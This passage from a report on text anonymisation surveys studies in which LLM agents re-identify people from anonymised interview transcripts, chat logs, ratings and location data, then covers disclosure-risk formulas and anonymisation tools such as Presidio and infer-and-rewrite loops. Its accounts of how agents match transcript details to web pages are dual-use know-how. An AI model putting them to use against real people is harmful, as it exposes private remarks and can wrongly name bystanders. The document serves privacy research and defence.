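*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, January 2026) describes an attack on the scientists' transcripts. A model found 24 that mentioned published work, and an agent searched the web for the publications. The agent reported very high confidence in seven cases. Li checked each of these transcripts against the publication's methods, timeline, team members and technical vocabulary, and accepted six. A match to a paper with several authors only narrows the scientist's identity to that group, but some of the matches were to a thesis, which has one author. In several interviews, the details that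 identified the project came out only because the AI interviewer asked follow-up questions.

Two other groups tried to identify people from the same 125 transcripts. Lermen and colleagues selected 33 scientists who had discussed past research. Their agent named 11, and the researchers rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's public profile. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports six confirmed identifications. The overlap among the three sets of identified people is unknown because none of the researchers published the names.

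In October, *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the attack to all 1,250 transcripts. A first pass produced confident answers for 124, but in 60 of these the model had found the published dataset instead of a person. Wen and Li repeated the search up to four times for each transcript that led to an individual. They generally counted a match only if the same name came up in at least three of four runs, with high confidence in at least two. This left 43 people, or 3.4 per cent.

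Repetition removes lucky guesses but not consistent mistakes, because a model that confuses an interviewee with a better-known colleague may do so every time. Li's comparison with the publications is a stronger check, but it also can't prove who gave the interview. The 3.4 per cent is therefore an estimate of the share of people a model repeatedly names, and some of those names may be wrong.

So that they could check each identification, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had given their names on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. The five best model configurations identified 47 to 48 per cent of them. Three models also identified 15 to 28 per cent from their training alone, without searching the web, so blocking searches would not stop every attack. A later section covers several defences that Wen and Li tested on the same transcripts.

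The 48 per cent figure is a poor guide to the risk for ordinary users, because the sample consists largely of journalists, film-makers, company founders and professors with public careers. Even within this sample, when only confident answers are counted, the models identified an average of 51 per cent of professors but 6 per cent of actors. A professor's field, university and publications together often describe only one person, while many actors share the same film credits.

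The main obstacle was finding a page about the right person. Once the person's name appeared in the search results, the models identified them correctly 91 per cent of the time. In about four-fifths of the remaining cases, the models named someone else, who may then be held responsible for an interview they did not give.

Only one of these studies used ordinary chatbot conversations. Ko and colleagues collected 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from at most 12 people in their own group and selected 30 that contained private matters. They masked names, email addresses and file paths, then gave the conversations to an agent. The agent correctly identified one person by combining a rough location, a role, a research topic and the dates of career events mentioned in different conversations. The researchers could confirm the answer because they knew who was in the group. One success among so few people shows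 that such linkage is possible, but it can't establish how often it happens.

### Film ratings and locations

Ko and colleagues also compared models with the older method on the Netflix data. In each trial, they sampled 1,000 anonymous users, copied a few of one user's ratings and altered some of the scores and dates. The intruder had to find the record the ratings came from.

With two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2 per cent of the time and the older method 56.0 per cent. The older method reached 60.2 per cent when it allowed dates to differ by 21 days instead of 14, which is the fairer comparison because the researchers had shifted dates by up to 21 days. Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3 per cent of the time, with large differences between trials. With eight ratings, all the methods succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time. The older method hardly works on free text, but for data already in columns,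 a language model's main advantage may be that it needs no specially written program.

Statisticians who work on disclosure control have run a similar test with location data. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone locations around their real homes and workplaces. AI agents then searched public web pages and registers for each phone's owner. The researchers also searched the web themselves and judged that 25 of the volunteers were identifiable.

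The agents named 19 people and correctly identified 18, or 72 per cent of the identifiable volunteers and 42 per cent of all 43. Each attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes. People listed in a public residential register were easier to find, while those in apartment blocks were often harder to identify because several households shared the address.

Thees and colleagues conclude that the field needs risk models that include AI agents, and protection methods with formal guarantees. The study supports the call for new risk models better than the call for guarantees. It used precise, unprotected locations from a small group in a country with good public registers. The researchers didn't test whether rounding the locations to a neighbourhood would have stopped the agents.

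### What a name adds

Identity disclosure matters mainly because it can reveal other facts about the person. In the invented file, an intruder who finds Omar's row learns one confidential fact, his depression, because the office chose to include only one confidential column. A transcript can contain many such facts, and once an intruder links it to a person, everything in it becomes information about that person, including remarks that had nothing to do with the link.

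In the Anthropic interviews, a scientist's description of a research project may be enough to identify them. The project was probably public already, but identifying the scientist also attaches their name to the rest of what they said anonymously. Li notes that some participants admitted doubts about their technical skills or criticised colleagues, and some described uses of AI that might break an employer's or journal's rules.

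In other kinds of data, identifying a person can expose more private material. Ko and colleagues had an agent examine 40 search histories that the internet company AOL had released, chosen because they repeatedly mentioned particular places, jobs or interests. They confirmed ten identities, which linked searches about illness, debt, legal disputes or family crises to known people. Thees and colleagues make the same point about location data, where a name turns a list of coordinates into a record of a known person's movements.

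In this kind of attribute disclosure, the user has already stated the confidential fact, for example by writing "I was diagnosed in March", so the intruder only has to identify the user correctly. Ordinary details about work can therefore expose a diagnosis mentioned elsewhere in the same history, even though neither would reveal much alone. By contrast, a model that infers diabetes from a question about metformin may be wrong even when the user's identity is known.

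### Whether de facto anonymity still holds

Statistical offices have long relied on the effort such an attack would take. In Germany, a 1981 law let them give researchers individual records only if identification was certain to be impossible. Merz, Vorgrimler and Zwick (2005), in *De facto anonymised microdata file on income tax statistics 1998*, report that hardly any data met this standard, and that the few files released often contained too little information for research. In 1987, parliament relaxed the rule to let offices share records with scientific institutions if identifying someone was possible "only with an excessive amount of time, expenses and manpower", a standard statisticians call de facto anonymity. Lenz, Rosemann and colleagues, in *Anonymising Business Micro Data*, consider data anonymous for scientific use if identifying someone would take more effort and money than it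 is worth.

Lermen and colleagues argue that the equivalent protection for people who write under a pseudonym no longer holds, and the reported costs support them. Li spent less than 50 cents and about four minutes on each attempt. The location study spent about $96 on its 43 attempts, or $5.35 for each correct name. In the intruder test on official data described earlier, people needed nearly five hours per target just to gather information. These figures exclude the cost of building the system and checking its answers, and Thees and colleagues didn't time a human analyst on the same task. Even so, an intruder can now afford to try thousands of targets and keep only the high-confidence matches.

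Low cost doesn't help an attacker when no public information identifies the speaker. Wen and Li's agents produced no verified match for more than 96 per cent of the Anthropic interviews, and 16 of the 43 Swiss volunteers could not be identified from public sources. The lack of a public page matching what they had said probably protected most of these people. That protection can weaken even if the released data doesn't change. Li points out that a scientist who described unpublished work may become identifiable when the paper appears.

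The argument also applies less directly to the files for which German law created the rule. The European Commission's *Access to microdata for scientific purposes* notes that only researchers at registered institutions in Germany may use them, so the effort needed to identify someone was never their only protection. Offices also blur or remove details before release, and none of these studies attacked a file that an office had protected this way.

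The legal test can still apply when attacks become cheaper, because it depends on whether the effort required is excessive, which can change over time. An office that approved a file in 2005 based on an analyst's time would have to repeat the assessment using an agent's costs. A few dollars and several minutes are hard to call excessive for a transcript in which someone describes a distinctive public career, so removing the names from such a transcript no longer makes it de facto anonymous.

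## Measuring risk against a population

An agent can trace a transcript to a scientist when very few people have done the research it describes. Statistical offices measure this kind of risk by counting the people who share a record's quasi-identifiers, because an intruder with fewer candidates is more likely to pick the right one.

### Counting the people who fit

Suppose a chatbot user lives in a city of 750,000 people and is a nurse, a man in his thirties and a father of twins. The percentages below are invented.

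| Detail | Share of the people left | People who fit |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the city | | 750,000 |
| Nurse | 1% | 7,500 |
| In their thirties | 20% | 1,500 |
| Man | 10% | 150 |
| Has twins | 2% | 3 |

An intruder who finds these three men and knows nothing else about the user has one chance in three of choosing correctly. In general:

risk = 1 ÷ number of people in the population who share the quasi-identifiers

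The table is correct only if each percentage describes the people left after the row above. Published figures are seldom that specific. An analyst would probably find the share of all nurses who are men and the share of all adults who have twins, then multiply them, which assumes the details are independent. If male nurses in their thirties are twice as likely as other adults to have twins, six people fit instead of three, and the risk falls to one in six.

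That difference could decide whether an office releases the record. A common rule requires a group of at least five, or a risk of at most 0.2, so a group of three nurses would fail and a group of six would pass. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) traces this rule to British guidance on health data, among other sources.

Five is one of several conventions. The LMU Open Science Center's *Assessing Privacy Risks* recommends groups of at least two or three for research data, and five where an intruder is likely to know who took part. *Evaluating Identity Disclosure Risk in Fully Synthetic Health Data* (El Emam, Mosquera and Bass, 2020) uses a risk limit of 0.09, which corresponds to a group of about 11. Krčo and colleagues also cite a United Nations limit of 5 per cent, which requires a group of 20. Hundepool and colleagues say that the acceptable level depends on each country's culture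 and each office's policy, and that statisticians have not agreed on how best to measure the risk.

### Estimating the group from a sample

An office that holds a census can count how many people share a given set of details. Most files come from surveys, however, and someone whose details are unique in a survey file may share them with many people outside it. *Measuring Risk*, an online guide to disclosure control, gives the example of a woman who is the only person in a small file with her combination of residence, education and work status. Her survey weight is 180, meaning that she represents about 180 people in the population, so the simple estimate of her risk is 1 in 180, or 0.6 per cent.

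The guide recommends a Bayesian estimate, which allows for uncertainty about the size of the group and gives a risk of 2.9 per cent. It describes the simple estimate as too high, but in its own table the simple estimate is lower than the Bayesian one for every record. The Bayesian estimate is higher because the group could contain 20 people or 400, and the small possible sizes raise the average risk more than the large ones reduce it.

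The US National Academies' *A Roadmap for Disclosure Avoidance* (2024) describes two measures of risk for a whole file. The first is the expected number of people who are unique in both the sample and the population. The second is the expected number of correct matches, which is the sum of the risks for everyone unique in the sample. If three people are unique in the sample and belong to population groups of one, three and six, their risks are 1, 1/3 and 1/6, so the expected number of correct matches is 1.5.

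A third measure needs only a count of the sample's singles (combinations that occur once) and pairs (combinations that occur twice). If *s* is the fraction of the population in the sample, the chance that a match to a single is correct is about:

*s* × singles ÷ (*s* × singles + 2 × (1 − *s*) × pairs)

For a 1 per cent sample with 500 singles and 200 pairs, this is 5 ÷ 401, or 1.2 per cent. When a small sample contains many pairs, most of its singles probably have matches outside the sample.

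Some statisticians have argued that samples give people plausible deniability, since an intruder can never be sure that a match is the right person. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, answered by estimating how sure the intruder can be about one particular person. If *p* is the probability that a random person has all the target's details, and *n* is the size of the population, then the chance that the target is unique is:

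uniqueness = (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

For the nurse, *p* is 3 in 750,000, so he has a 5 per cent chance of being the only one. A second formula averages over the possible sizes of the group to give the chance that a match is right, called correctness. For the nurse, this is 32 per cent, close to the simple one in three.

They applied the method to a famous case in which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used postcode, date of birth and sex to find the medical records of William Weld, a governor of Massachusetts. They estimated that Weld had a 58 per cent chance of being unique and that Sweeney's match had a 77 per cent chance of being correct. If the records had also shown that Weld had five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8 per cent.

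The method estimates from a sample how each pair of attributes is related, so it does not have to assume that attributes are independent. It works well even when the sample contains only 1 per cent of the population. When it estimated a more than 95 per cent chance that someone was unique in the US data, it was wrong about 5 per cent of the time. But it needs a sample that records all the attributes for the same people. No such sample exists for most of what people tell a chatbot, though a census bureau has one for age and occupation.

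### When the details are guesses

In a survey file, the nurse's age and job are answers he gave. In a conversation, an intruder may have to infer all five of his details. If each guess is 90 per cent likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

The intruder then has a 59 per cent chance of searching the right group and a one in three chance of choosing the right man from it, so the overall chance of identifying the user is about 20 per cent. The other 41 per cent of the time, the group doesn't contain the user, and anyone the intruder names is the wrong person.

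El Emam and colleagues use the same calculation for recording errors in health data. They put the average error rate at 4.26 per cent per variable, so five variables are all correct about 80 per cent of the time. They also cite a review of earlier attacks, in which intruders could verify only 23 per cent of suspected matches.

An intruder can drop a doubtful guess, but more people will then fit the remaining ones. Without the guess about twins, the other four are all right 66 per cent of the time, but 150 people fit them. Using a detail that the user stated outright does not make the intruder less certain. Two conversations that reveal the same five facts can therefore carry different risks, depending on how many of the facts the user stated.

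### A benchmark built from census records

RAT-Bench is the most direct attempt to apply these measures to text. Krčo and colleagues drew 100 profiles from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. For each person, they chose five of nine quasi-identifiers (state, sex, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship) and added an invented direct identifier, such as a phone number or address. They then used GPT-4.1 to write a medical consultation, chatbot conversation or meeting that revealed these details.

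Each profile appears in three versions. The first gives the details in a standard form, such as "I live in the state of California, CA." The second gives them in an unusual form, such as "cali" or a phone number with words between the digits. The third only implies them, for instance by mentioning trips to work on BART, a rail system around San Francisco. The implied version contains no direct identifiers, since people can't realistically hint at a phone number in conversation.

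After an anonymisation tool processed each text, GPT-4.1 played the intruder and guessed the details from what was left. If it recovered a direct identifier, the researchers set the risk to 1. Otherwise, they applied Rocher and colleagues' method to the quasi-identifiers it had guessed correctly to calculate the chance of picking out the right person from the US population. They counted anyone with a risk above 0.2 as re-identified.

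The table shows the percentage of people re-identified. The first six tools mainly look for phrases such as names and dates, TEM replaces words with similar ones, and the others are language models given written instructions.

| Tool | Standard form | Unusual form | Only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure | **22%** | **33%** | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Scrubadub | 37% | 89% | 29% |
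| GliNER | 67% | 71% | 28% |
| UniNER | 41% | 81% | 37% |
| Textwash | 39% | 55% | 32% |
| TEM | about 90% | 85% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1, Anthropic's instructions | 26% | 58% | **19%** |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's instructions | 48% | 64% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Anthropic's instructions | 37% | 72% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1, Rescriber instructions | 45% | 76% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Rescriber instructions | 36% | 63% | 25% |
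| Average of the tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

Azure protected the most people when the text stated the details, partly because it also deleted harmless words such as "patient". GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's instructions came second for details in standard form and left more of the text intact. Krčo and colleagues describe language models as more robust to unusual wording, which is true for direct identifiers. Such wording still more than doubled GPT-4.1's overall failure rate, from 26 to 58 per cent.

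When the text only implied the details, the average tool barely reduced re-identification, from 32 to 28 per cent. Re-identification was higher with UniNER and Gemini than with no tool, probably because of chance variation in the intruder's guesses. With 100 profiles, differences of a few points are too small to rank the tools.

Risk also grew with the number of identifying details in a text. TEM failed to protect a third of people when a text contained one direct identifier and no quasi-identifiers, and 94 per cent when it contained five direct identifiers. Presidio left 60 per cent of people identifiable when a text contained nine quasi-identifiers and no direct identifier. These texts were no longer than 2,000 words, and a tool has many more chances to miss a detail in a long conversation history.

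Results in other languages depended on the tool. Presidio's failure rate for details in standard form rose from 48 per cent in English to 88 per cent in Spanish and 86 per cent in Chinese, while the rates for Azure and GPT-4.1 changed by at most two percentage points. *Do Text Anonymizers Generalize Across Contexts?* repeated the test in Malaysian English and Malay, using Malaysian census data and identifiers. Language models again best balanced protection and usefulness, with 23 to 29 per cent of people re-identified from stated details.

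### What happens when the list is incomplete

Krčo and colleagues also tested an iterative anonymiser, in which one model guesses the writer's attributes and another rewrites the text to prevent the guesses. The anonymiser needs a list of attributes to hide, and they tried four lists.

| Attributes on the list | Standard form | Unusual form | Only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 that the benchmark tests | 2% | 18% | 18% |
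| The same 15 and ten others | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Five of the 15, chosen at random | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| Presidio's general list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

The iterative anonymiser beat every tool in the previous table on stated details when it had the complete list. With a third of the list, it was no better than the average tool on details in standard form. An anonymiser for real conversations would have results closer to those in the last two rows, because nobody can specify in advance which facts will identify a particular user.

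Naming the attributes had a smaller effect on a model that rewrote the text only once. On 50 of the profiles, adding all 15 attributes to Anthropic's instructions reduced GPT-4.1's failure rate from 30 to 14 per cent for details in standard form, but only from 18 to 16 per cent for implied details. The rates were much lower with instructions from Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising conversations, at 4 per cent for details in standard form and 1 per cent for implied details. However, those instructions replaced each text with a summary of at most two sentences, which left little information for an intruder or anyone else to use.

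These percentages are useful for comparing tools, but they don't estimate how many chatbot users an intruder could identify. The researchers selected people whose five quasi-identifiers gave at least a 90 per cent chance of a correct match, which is why nearly everyone was identifiable before anonymisation when the text stated the details. They also instructed GPT-4.1 to reveal every chosen detail, whereas real users write without such an instruction. Because GPT-4.1 wrote the texts, attacked them and served as one of the tools, the results may partly reflect how well a model interprets hints it wrote itself.

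The calculation also gives the intruder an advantage that a real one lacks, because it discards the wrong guesses. If the model gets four details right and the occupation wrong, the benchmark calculates the risk from those four. A real intruder wouldn't know which guess to discard, and would search for someone with the wrong job. The intruder would also need a list that links names to these attributes, and no public list covers every American's occupation, education and marital status.

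Other choices understate the risk. The intruder guesses only the chosen attributes, so a distinctive hobby or an unusual illness mentioned elsewhere in the text does not raise the score. The population used is also that of the whole United States, whereas a colleague or neighbour would have only a few hundred people to consider.

### Measuring what an intruder learns

Group size measures identity disclosure, so it gives Anna, in the invented file, a risk of one half although an intruder can be certain of her diagnosis. Statisticians who study synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones, use a measure that captures this. The correct attribution probability for a person is:

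released records with the person's quasi-identifiers and true confidential value ÷ released records with the person's quasi-identifiers

| Person | Rows that fit | Rows that fit and have the true diagnosis | Correct attribution probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Anna | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ruth | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Jan | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Piet | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average is 0.8. A differential version compares this with a baseline of 0.28, the average success rate of an intruder who ignores the quasi-identifiers and picks a diagnosis at random from the column.

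Variants differ in how they treat people who match no released record, which is common with synthetic data. One version scores them as zero, another leaves them out, and a generalised version uses the most similar records instead. A targeted version considers only the cases where all the matching records have the same confidential value, and calculates how often that value is correct. An intruder would feel sure in these cases, so this version is the most relevant to someone who acts only on confident guesses.

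El Emam and colleagues add a test of whether the intruder learns anything new. In their example, a population contains one European, who earns $70,000, and one North African, who earns $95,000. A synthetic file also has one record of each origin, with an income of $110,000 for the European and $100,000 for the North African. An intruder can match both people but learns something close to the truth only about the North African. The full test also accounts for how unusual the true value is, because learning that someone has an average income reveals little. By this measure, the risk was 0.0198 for a synthetic version of a hospital file and 0.0086 for a synthetic version of a file of Canadian Covid-19 cases, both well below their limit of 0.09.

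None of these fractions works directly on a conversation, because no two histories match, so the denominator would always be one. A version for text could instead use the probability that the intruder's model assigns to the person's true value after reading the text. In the earlier example, a user with diabetes who asks about metformin would score 0.67, against a baseline of 0.10.

To calculate such a score, researchers need people's true attributes from a source other than the text, such as a survey. They have to decide in advance what the intruder already knows and which attribute is the target. They also have to check the model's probabilities against known cases.

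A targeted version is easier because researchers can count only the answers a model gives with high confidence. They should also report the share of cases those answers cover, as the study of simulated mental health conversations did.

### Asking a model how many people fit

A user about to send a message has no census data to check it against. In *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could estimate how many people match the details in a message from the text alone. Their method, BRANCH, follows the same steps as the nurse calculation. The model selects the personal details, orders them and decides which depend on each other. It then turns each detail into a question, such as what percentage of a town's technology workers are mothers, answers it from what it learned in training, and multiplies the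 results.

The researchers tested this on 66 Reddit posts and 40 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Trained annotators produced the reference answers by doing the same calculation by hand with published statistics. The annotators' method was off by 22 per cent on average for 100 groups whose true size was known from official records.

With OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, BRANCH's estimates were within a factor of five of the annotators' figure 73 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent when the same model reasoned step by step without BRANCH. BRANCH's rate was close to the human one, since two annotators were within a factor of five of each other 79 per cent of the time.

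The study also found that GPT-4o's success rate on Reddit posts fell from 67 to 48 per cent when it treated all details as independent. For example, one post mentioned both autism and social anxiety, and a model that ignored the connection used the general rate of social anxiety, 10 per cent, although the rate among autistic people is about 50 per cent. Treating details as independent made no difference to the success rate for the ChatGPT conversations, but 40 conversations are too few to conclude that the assumption is safe there.

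A factor of five is a wide margin near the threshold. If five people fit a post, estimates of 1 and 25 both count as correct, but only the second would reassure the writer. With a margin of a factor of two, the success rate drops to 40 per cent. In 12 per cent of cases, BRANCH with o3-mini overestimated the number of people who fit a post by more than a factor of five, and so understated the risk. Step-by-step reasoning produced worse errors, including an estimate of 2.5 million people for a post that fitted only one.

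Repeating the calculation helps catch such errors. Over five runs with GPT-4o, the average estimate was within the margin 86 per cent of the time when the runs broadly agreed and 49 per cent when they did not. A warning tool could show an estimate only when the runs agree.

The estimate assumes an intruder who knows every detail in the post, such as a close friend, so a group of one doesn't mean that any stranger could name the writer. The researchers also gave the models a human-annotated list of the personal details in each text. Without the list, GPT-4o's success rate with step-by-step reasoning fell from 55 to 50 per cent. No text in the study contained more than about ten details, and a year of conversations could contain far more.

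### Details that nobody has counted

Zheng and colleagues' annotators could not find a statistic for every detail. Of the details without one, they marked some, such as having two knee injuries, as important to the risk anyway, and others, such as feeling sad, as infeasible to estimate. Nobody publishes counts for most of what people mention to a chatbot. A health service may know how many people in a town are on dialysis, but nobody records how many of them used to referee under-nines football and now have treatment on Saturdays.

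Evert (2025) points out in *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text* that most research in this field concerns databases, where researchers assume they know both the full data and the intruder's background knowledge. They can then calculate the size of each group. With a conversation, they know neither, and the list of quasi-identifiers is open-ended.

Including every detail doesn't solve the problem. Each detail shrinks the group of people who match, so almost any long history describes only one person, and a measure that gives everyone the maximum risk doesn't distinguish cautious users from careless ones. The result then depends on which details a particular intruder could know, which requires a judgement about scenarios and can't be counted.

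A partial count can still show that a text fails a threshold. If the details with known statistics narrow the group to three people, further details can't enlarge it, so the text fails a threshold of five against an intruder who knows those details. A text that passes may still identify its writer through details the count leaves out. For example, six nurses might fit the description of the father of twins, but perhaps only one of them also keeps bees.

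## Removing and generalising what the text says

The beekeeping nurse could leave beekeeping out of his messages, which would be suppression, or call himself a "healthcare worker", which would be generalisation. Statistical offices use both methods. They often have to hide more than the value they want to protect, because readers may be able to work out that value from what is left.

### Hiding other values to protect one

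Suppose an office wants to publish the invented table below, but considers the three epilepsy patients in Milford too few to reveal.

| Town | Asthma | Diabetes | Epilepsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milford | 12 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Eastham | 9 | 7 | 6 | 22 |
| Total | 21 | 12 | 9 | 42 |

If the office blanks out only the 3, a reader can recover it from the row total: 20 − 12 − 5 = 3. The office has to hide another cell in the row, such as the 5, so that the reader knows only that the two hidden cells add up to 8. This isn't enough, because the columns have totals too, and 9 − 6 gives the 3 again. The office also hides the 6 in the Eastham row, along with the 7, since the Eastham total would otherwise reveal the 6.

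| Town | Asthma | Diabetes | Epilepsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milford | 12 | hidden | hidden | 20 |
| Eastham | 9 | hidden | hidden | 22 |
| Total | 21 | 12 | 9 | 42 |

The published figures are now consistent with any number of epilepsy patients in Milford from 0 to 8. Daalmans and de Waal (2010), in *An Improved Formulation of the Disclosure Auditing Problem for Secondary Cell Suppression*, call hiding the sensitive cell "primary suppression" and hiding the others "secondary suppression". Offices try to avoid hiding the totals, and sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data* always treats them as part of the table.

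The office can calculate the range from 0 to 8 before it publishes anything, because it knows every cell and every sum, and no count can be negative. No reader who has only the table can narrow that range, but a doctor who knows that Milford has five diabetes patients can subtract them from 8 and get the 3. sdcTools' *Frequency tables* warns that readers may deduce small counts in this way from other information.

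### Deleting a city from a message

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot: "Since we moved to Wellington I take the cable car up to the botanic garden most Sundays. The wind cancelled my ferry across the strait again. Can you help me apologise to my sister?" If an editor deletes only "Wellington", the message still mentions the cable car, the garden, the ferry and the wind. Few cities have all four, so a reader can work out which city it is. If the editor also deletes the cable car and the garden, the message still describes a windy port on a strait.

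For their survey, Wang, Feamster and colleagues asked ChatGPT to hide the location in a comment about a ghost in "Munich's Residenz", a former royal palace. ChatGPT changed the name to "a famous palace" but kept the references to an executed monarch and ornate halls, and a model could still infer Munich. One survey participant hid the location by writing "local ghost story spot" and, as a form of secondary suppression, referring to the monarch only as a man and dropping the word "ornate".

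Nobody can calculate which extra edits a text needs. For a table, the office has a complete list of the cells and the sums that connect them. A conversation has no list of clues, and an intruder can connect a clue to a fact using anything they know or can look up. Outside knowledge like the doctor's is an exception with tables but normal with conversations. Clues may also be in other messages, such as last month's question about earthquake insurance.

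An editor can still remove a detail and test whether a reader can guess it from the remaining text. The most widely used tools skip this test.

### Tools that look for names

Microsoft's Presidio and the similar service in its Azure cloud use named entity recognition to label names, dates and similar phrases, then delete each labelled phrase or replace it with a placeholder. In RAT-Bench, such tools did little to protect people whose details the text only implied.

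They also delete too much. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* criticises them for masking every date or place, whether or not it helps to identify anyone. Grötzner and Tippe, in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, give two examples from Presidio. It replaced "Russians" and "Siberians" with placeholders in a question about the Mongol invasions, which made the question impossible to answer. In another request, it mistook part of a line of code for a web address and corrupted the code, but left in the name of a confidential project.

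*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested Azure's tool against an intruder who already knows something about the target. Some records were summaries of real ChatGPT conversations, and others were descriptions of patients from medical exam questions. The intruder had three reworded facts from the original record and searched the edited records for the best match. A model then checked how much of the original information the matching record still contained.

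After Azure's redaction, 74 per cent of the information remained in both collections. Untouched records scored only 85 per cent on the same measure, partly because the search sometimes picked the wrong record. The tool therefore removed about 11 percentage points of what the intruder could otherwise have found.

The share of information that survives is also a poor measure of harm. It counts harmless facts, such as a normal lung examination, and facts that a medical researcher would want to keep. The rate at which the intruder finds the right record is a better guide to identity disclosure. For the ChatGPT conversations, this rate fell from 97 per cent for untouched text to 82 per cent after redaction. The target was always in the collection, which gave the intruder an advantage that many real ones lack.

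### Generalisation that stays true

A placeholder such as "organisation" gives the reader very little information. A generalisation is less precise than the original phrase but still true. In *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks*, Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues (2024) generalise phrases in a text and test whether a model can infer the originals.

The method starts with a document in which someone has already marked the revealing phrases. It replaces names and reference numbers with placeholders. For most other phrases, a language model writes five broader replacements and sorts them from most to least specific. For each replacement, the model then makes five guesses at the original phrase, using the whole edited document as context. The method uses the most specific replacement for which every guess is wrong. If the model guesses the original from all five replacements,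 the method uses a label such as "organisation" instead.

In one example, the phrase to hide is "Catholic". The most specific replacement is "Christian", but the method chooses "monotheist", from which the model can't recover the original. The test resembles a statistical office's check on a table, because it shows whether the rest of the document reveals the hidden value.

Pilán and colleagues tried the method on rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. To measure usefulness, they had a program group the documents by content before and after editing, and compared the groupings. To measure risk, they trained another program on other parts of the rulings and had it guess whom each edited document was about. The table shows the results for 127 documents.

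| What replaces the marked phrases | Similarity of the groupings | People correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 14 |
| Labels such as "organisation" | 64% | 17 |
| Invented details from Presidio | 66% | 15 |
| Truthful generalisations | **80%** | 16 |

Generalisation kept the documents far more useful than deletion did, and the program identified only two more people than it did after deletion. In a separate manual check, 93 per cent of the generalisations were true, compared with 20 per cent of Presidio's replacements. Presidio had changed Turkish, Polish and British people into Brazilians, Canadians and Mexicans. The next section discusses false details as protection.

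The risk figures are less convincing than the usefulness figures. The program playing the intruder was small and couldn't search the web, and an agent with web search might identify many more people. The model that generalised the text also sometimes failed to do so, offering "jobless" and "out of work" as replacements for "unemployed". And in this test, law students had marked the phrases to hide, which nobody does for a chatbot conversation.

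### The infer-and-rewrite loop

A language model can find the revealing phrases itself by trying to profile the writer. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, turned the kind of attack they had tested on Reddit profiles into a method of editing:

1. The editor lists the attributes to hide. The researchers used eight, including age, sex, location and occupation.
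2. One model reads the text, tries to infer each attribute and explains its reasoning.
3. If it can't infer any of them, the process stops.
4. Otherwise, a second model receives the text and the inferences, and removes or generalises the words behind them.
5. The process returns to step 2 with the new text. It also stops after a fixed number of rounds, even if the first model can still infer something.

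With the Wellington message, the inferring model might first point to the cable car, and the rewriting model would remove it. In the next round, the inferring model might point to the ferry and the wind. The message could end up as "Bad weather cancelled my trip again. Can you help me apologise to my sister?" The chatbot can still write the apology, because nothing in it depends on the city.

Staab and colleagues tested the loop on 426 short Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 both editing the text and playing the final intruder.

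| Version of the text | Attributes the intruder inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 86.7% |
| After Azure's redaction | 66.3% |
| After three rounds of the loop | 45.3% |
| After five rounds of the loop | **41.6%** |

This result depends on the inferences. Without them, five rounds of rewriting by GPT-4 protected the text less than two rounds of the full loop. In a study, 50 participants rated 93 per cent of the loop's rewritten texts as usable in an online conversation, compared with 37 per cent of the texts redacted by Azure.

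Precise facts were the easiest to hide. After three rounds, the intruder named the right city 1.3 per cent of the time, against 24.6 per cent after Azure's redaction, but it still named the right country 46.1 per cent of the time. This is good for most users, because a city narrows down the writer much further than a country does.

The loop is less effective against an intruder who already knows something about the target. In a test by Xin and colleagues, an intruder who knew three facts about the target still found the right ChatGPT conversation 65 per cent of the time after three rounds of the loop. One reason is that the loop hides only the attributes on its list, and the three facts could be about anything. RAT-Bench showed the same weakness when the list was incomplete.

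The loop can also stop while the text is still revealing if the model that makes the inferences is weaker than the intruder or has less information about the target. If the model checks one message at a time, it can pass two messages that reveal a city only when read together.

In other cases the loop has no good stopping point. Staab and colleagues describe comments about shades of lipstick from which it had removed every direct sign of the writer's sex. GPT-4 still guessed correctly that the writer was a woman, and only changing the subject would have prevented that. The guess relies on a stereotype about who wears lipstick, and some of the remaining 41.6 per cent consists of similar guesses. The researchers didn't subtract a baseline, so the table doesn't show how much the edited text still discloses about the individual writer.

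### A defence tested on 53 interviews

The loop's fixed list is a particular problem when the intruder can search the web, because a scientist's unusual project may identify them better than their age or income. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, extended the method to deal with this. They worked with 53 of Anthropic's interviews about AI at work, each of which an earlier attack had traced to one person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors.

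In their system, AURA, a model first searches the web and extends the list of eight attributes with any other details that could identify this particular speaker. AURA then runs the infer-and-rewrite loop and compares the result with the original to find the passages that changed. It blanks out those passages in the original transcript and writes several sets of replacements, starting from the loop's wording. One model checks what each version still reveals, and another checks how much research content it has lost. AURA picks the version that reveals least and breaks ties by usefulness.

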